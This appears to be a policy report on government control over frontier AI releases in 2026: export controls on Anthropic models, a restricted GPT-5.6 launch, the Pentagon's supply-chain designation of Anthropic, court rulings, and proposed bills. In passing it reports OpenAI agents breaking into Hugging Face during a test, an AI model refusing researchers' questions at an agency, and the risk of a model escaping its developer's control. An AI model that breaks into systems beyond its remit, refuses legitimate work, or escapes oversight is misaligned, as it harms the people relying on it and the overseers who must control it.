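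Anthropic had said in writing that it wanted the models online, and it took them offline anyway. By Dahl's measure, the government's power over this decision was close to the maximum. The company even changed the product to block what it considered routine defensive work.

The directive worked because Anthropic and its partners still hosted the models and nobody had published the weights. Stopping the models took less knowledge than deciding when to bring them back. An official could order the suspension after reading one report, but judging the new safeguards required testers at CAISI and engineers at Anthropic.

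### A request that worked like an order

On 2 June, ten days before the directive, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the government and developers would choose together. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models qualified, using a classified test of their hacking abilities.

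The order states that its section on releases does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. But it leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, so the Commerce Department still used export controls despite the promise of a voluntary scheme. The order also does not limit how long a model can be restricted to trusted partners before its public release.

The framework did not exist yet when OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 later that month. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, asked the company to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Government testing was less new, since OpenAI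 had already provided early access to its previous model for that purpose, Rozen reported in May in *OpenAI provided GPT-5.5 to US for national security testing, executive said* (2026).

OpenAI began the limited release on 26 June. Quartz (2026) reported that there would be 20 partners and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told employees the government was approving access "customer by customer". In practice, the government could therefore approve or reject each customer, though no law gave it that right.

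Altman did not object to extensive safety testing, but he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July that the government had cleared a wide release. OpenAI launched the model publicly the next day.

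| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the intervention | Export control directive | Request |
| Timing | Three days after release | Before release |
| Who could not use the model | Foreigners under the order, everyone in practice | Everyone except approved partners |
| Developer's complaint | The evidence was weak and the process unfair | The government should not choose customers |
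| Duration | 18 days until the controls ended | 13 days until public release |

### Why did OpenAI agree?

OpenAI said a limited start offered the best path to a wide release in the following weeks. Altman told employees the same, according to The Information. The company did not say what it expected to happen if it refused, so any account of its other motives is an inference.

The directive to Anthropic is probably an important part of the answer. Two weeks before OpenAI's launch, the government had taken Anthropic's best models off the market. After that, any threat would have been believable, so the government no longer needed to make one explicitly.

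A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could change a company's decision. Suppose each day of a limited release costs OpenAI 1 unit, while each day of a forced shutdown costs 3 because customers have already built products on the model. A 13-day limited release costs 13 units and an 18-day shutdown costs 54, so OpenAI should accept the request if it thinks refusing carries more than a 24% chance of a shutdown. OpenAI might have put that chance near zero before 12 June.

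Government contracts may have contributed too. OpenAI had a contract with the Pentagon, which had blacklisted Anthropic in March after a disagreement over terms. Both companies had also filed confidentially to go public, and investors might have worried about a developer whose next product the government could block. However, OpenAI was reportedly considering delaying its offering until 2027, which would have made investors' reaction less urgent. Nobody has published evidence that contracts or investors affected the decision, so both are weaker explanations than the fear of another directive.

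OpenAI also had reasons other than fear to cooperate. Altman agreed with part of what the government wanted, and the company hoped to influence the permanent framework. The delay was also only two weeks. As with the delays OpenAI's safety committee requested, agreeing to it is little evidence that the company would agree to wait six months.

### The Pentagon's dispute over military uses

A developer's control over deployment includes the terms it sets for customers. The US military started using Claude in its operations in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In July 2025, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War. The department could use Claude for military work, but Anthropic insisted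 on keeping some limits.

The two sides later disagreed over those limits. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. On this view, elected officials and the law should determine what the armed forces do, in keeping with civilian control of the military, and a supplier should have no veto. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or refuse its business, but argues that a supplier cannot reserve control over lawful operations that depend on its product.

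Negotiations broke down in February 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk and issued the formal determination four days later, on 3 March. The department relied on two laws that let it exclude suppliers who might endanger its systems. Such a designation lets it tell contractors to stop using Claude on department work, though they can generally still use it elsewhere.

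The order of those events became part of the dispute. In October, 17 former national security officials told the appeals court that a genuine review would have identified a threat and considered alternatives before anyone announced the result. They also warned that no company could keep its safety commitments if it could be blacklisted for a safeguard the Pentagon disliked, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

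Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts, which reached opposite results.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court, San Francisco | Ruled for Anthropic at a preliminary stage |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court, Washington | Refused to suspend the other designation during the case |
| 27 August | Federal district court, San Francisco | Found one designation unlawful |
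| 25 September | Federal appeals court, Washington | Upheld the other by two votes to one |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about the use of AI. She doubted that the department really saw the company as a saboteur, since it had kept negotiating a contract with it right after the announcement. The department had also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, a law for obtaining supplies the country needs.

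The appeals court in Washington asked whether Hegseth's determination was reasonable, and resolved doubts in the government's favour because national security was at stake. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the government had evidence of Claude refusing to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Anthropic had also said that a possible operation would violate its terms. The majority accepted that a refusal during combat could lead to deaths. They held that the statute before them, unlike the one in the San Francisco case, did not require the supplier to have bad intentions, though the dissenting judge thought it did.

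The different statutes explain part of the conflict between the rulings, but the courts also disagreed about why the government acted. The majority in Washington attributed the designation to the failed negotiations and found no causal connection with Anthropic's public statements. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) criticises this finding as inconsistent with the San Francisco ruling. It also raises the question of whether a cloud company that threatens to cut off a government customer over unpaid bills could now count as a supply-chain risk.

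In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The Washington designation remains in force unless a court changes the result.

Neither side has got the contract it wanted. The department can keep Claude out of its contractors' work, but this does not give it a version of Claude without Anthropic's limits. The department is also still interested in Anthropic's Mythos models for their cybersecurity abilities, which gives the company some bargaining power. The government had much more control in June, when it wanted Anthropic to stop doing something, than in February, when it wanted a product on different terms.

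### Which laws move the decision?

European law comes closest to giving a public authority the final say over a model that is already on sale. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it in the European market. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

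The Commission's power is still a veto, since a developer does not need its approval before launching a model. As of early December 2026, the Commission was not publicly known to have forced any model off the market under these powers.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety policies but leaves the release decision to the developers. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. But if a company follows its own policy and reports what the law requires, officials cannot use SB 53 to stop a launch they consider reckless. The attorneys general secured the power to halt releases for OpenAI's safety committee by negotiating over the company's restructuring, which gave them leverage that SB 53 does not provide.

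Illinois's SB 315 also relies on disclosure and outside audits. An auditor who finds that a developer ignored its safety policy can make the violation harder to hide, but has no right to block the model's release.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic met administration officials on 3 December to set dates for carrying it out, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and they will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance. If a committee finds that its company has broken the accord, the government gains no legal right to block a release.

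Outsiders know even less about the framework that Trump ordered in June. The White House said it had met the 1 August deadline but would not disclose the contents (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The public therefore cannot check what happens when a developer wants to launch and the government's testers want more time, which is the most important detail.

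| Instrument | What it lets the government do | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Cut off foreign users | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June |
| Informal request | Ask for a delay or a limited release | GPT-5.6, June |
| US supply-chain law | Exclude a supplier from Pentagon work | Anthropic, March |
| EU AI Act | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | No known withdrawal |
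| California and Illinois laws | Require reports or audits | OpenAI published a policy to comply with California's law |
| White House accord | Seek voluntary controls and audits | Companies agreed on deadlines |

So far, the US government has interrupted releases with export controls, which it did not design for reviewing AI launches, and with a request that had no legal force. Developers can learn little from either about what they must do to get their next model approved.

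### Would Congress create an approval right?

By early December, Congress had not enacted a federal approval scheme. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists several proposals that would give officials power over the development or release of models. The proposals differ mainly in who must act to stop a model and what happens if nobody does.

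The American AI Security Act, which two members of the House introduced on 10 November, would come close to giving the government a true approval right. Developers would have to give the NSA access before a covered model's first release and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The agency would have 30 days to evaluate the model, extendable by another 30. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deployment. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

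That last provision makes staffing important. If the NSA has enough experts for two reviews at a time and each takes the full 60 days, it can finish about 12 a year. If developers submit 20 models and major updates that year, about eight could be released without a finished review, even though the law requires one.

The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican congressman introduced in June, would instead let the commerce secretary issue an emergency order if a developer's activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The order could restrict development and internal use as well as deployment, so it could apply to a test like the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The secretary would have to learn of the danger in time and consider it serious enough.

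Senate negotiators were working on a draft bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that the draft would also override state AI laws. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go further by requiring companies to get a new federal department's approval before deploying certain advanced models. That bill remained in committee, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide).

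Anthropic's own proposal is much narrower. Under the draft described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend the model.

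If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is accurate, the June directive would almost certainly have failed that test. Requiring the government to go before a judge would protect developers from orders based on weak or secret evidence. It would also slow the government down when the evidence was good, and a few days can matter if a developer is about to publish a model's weights.
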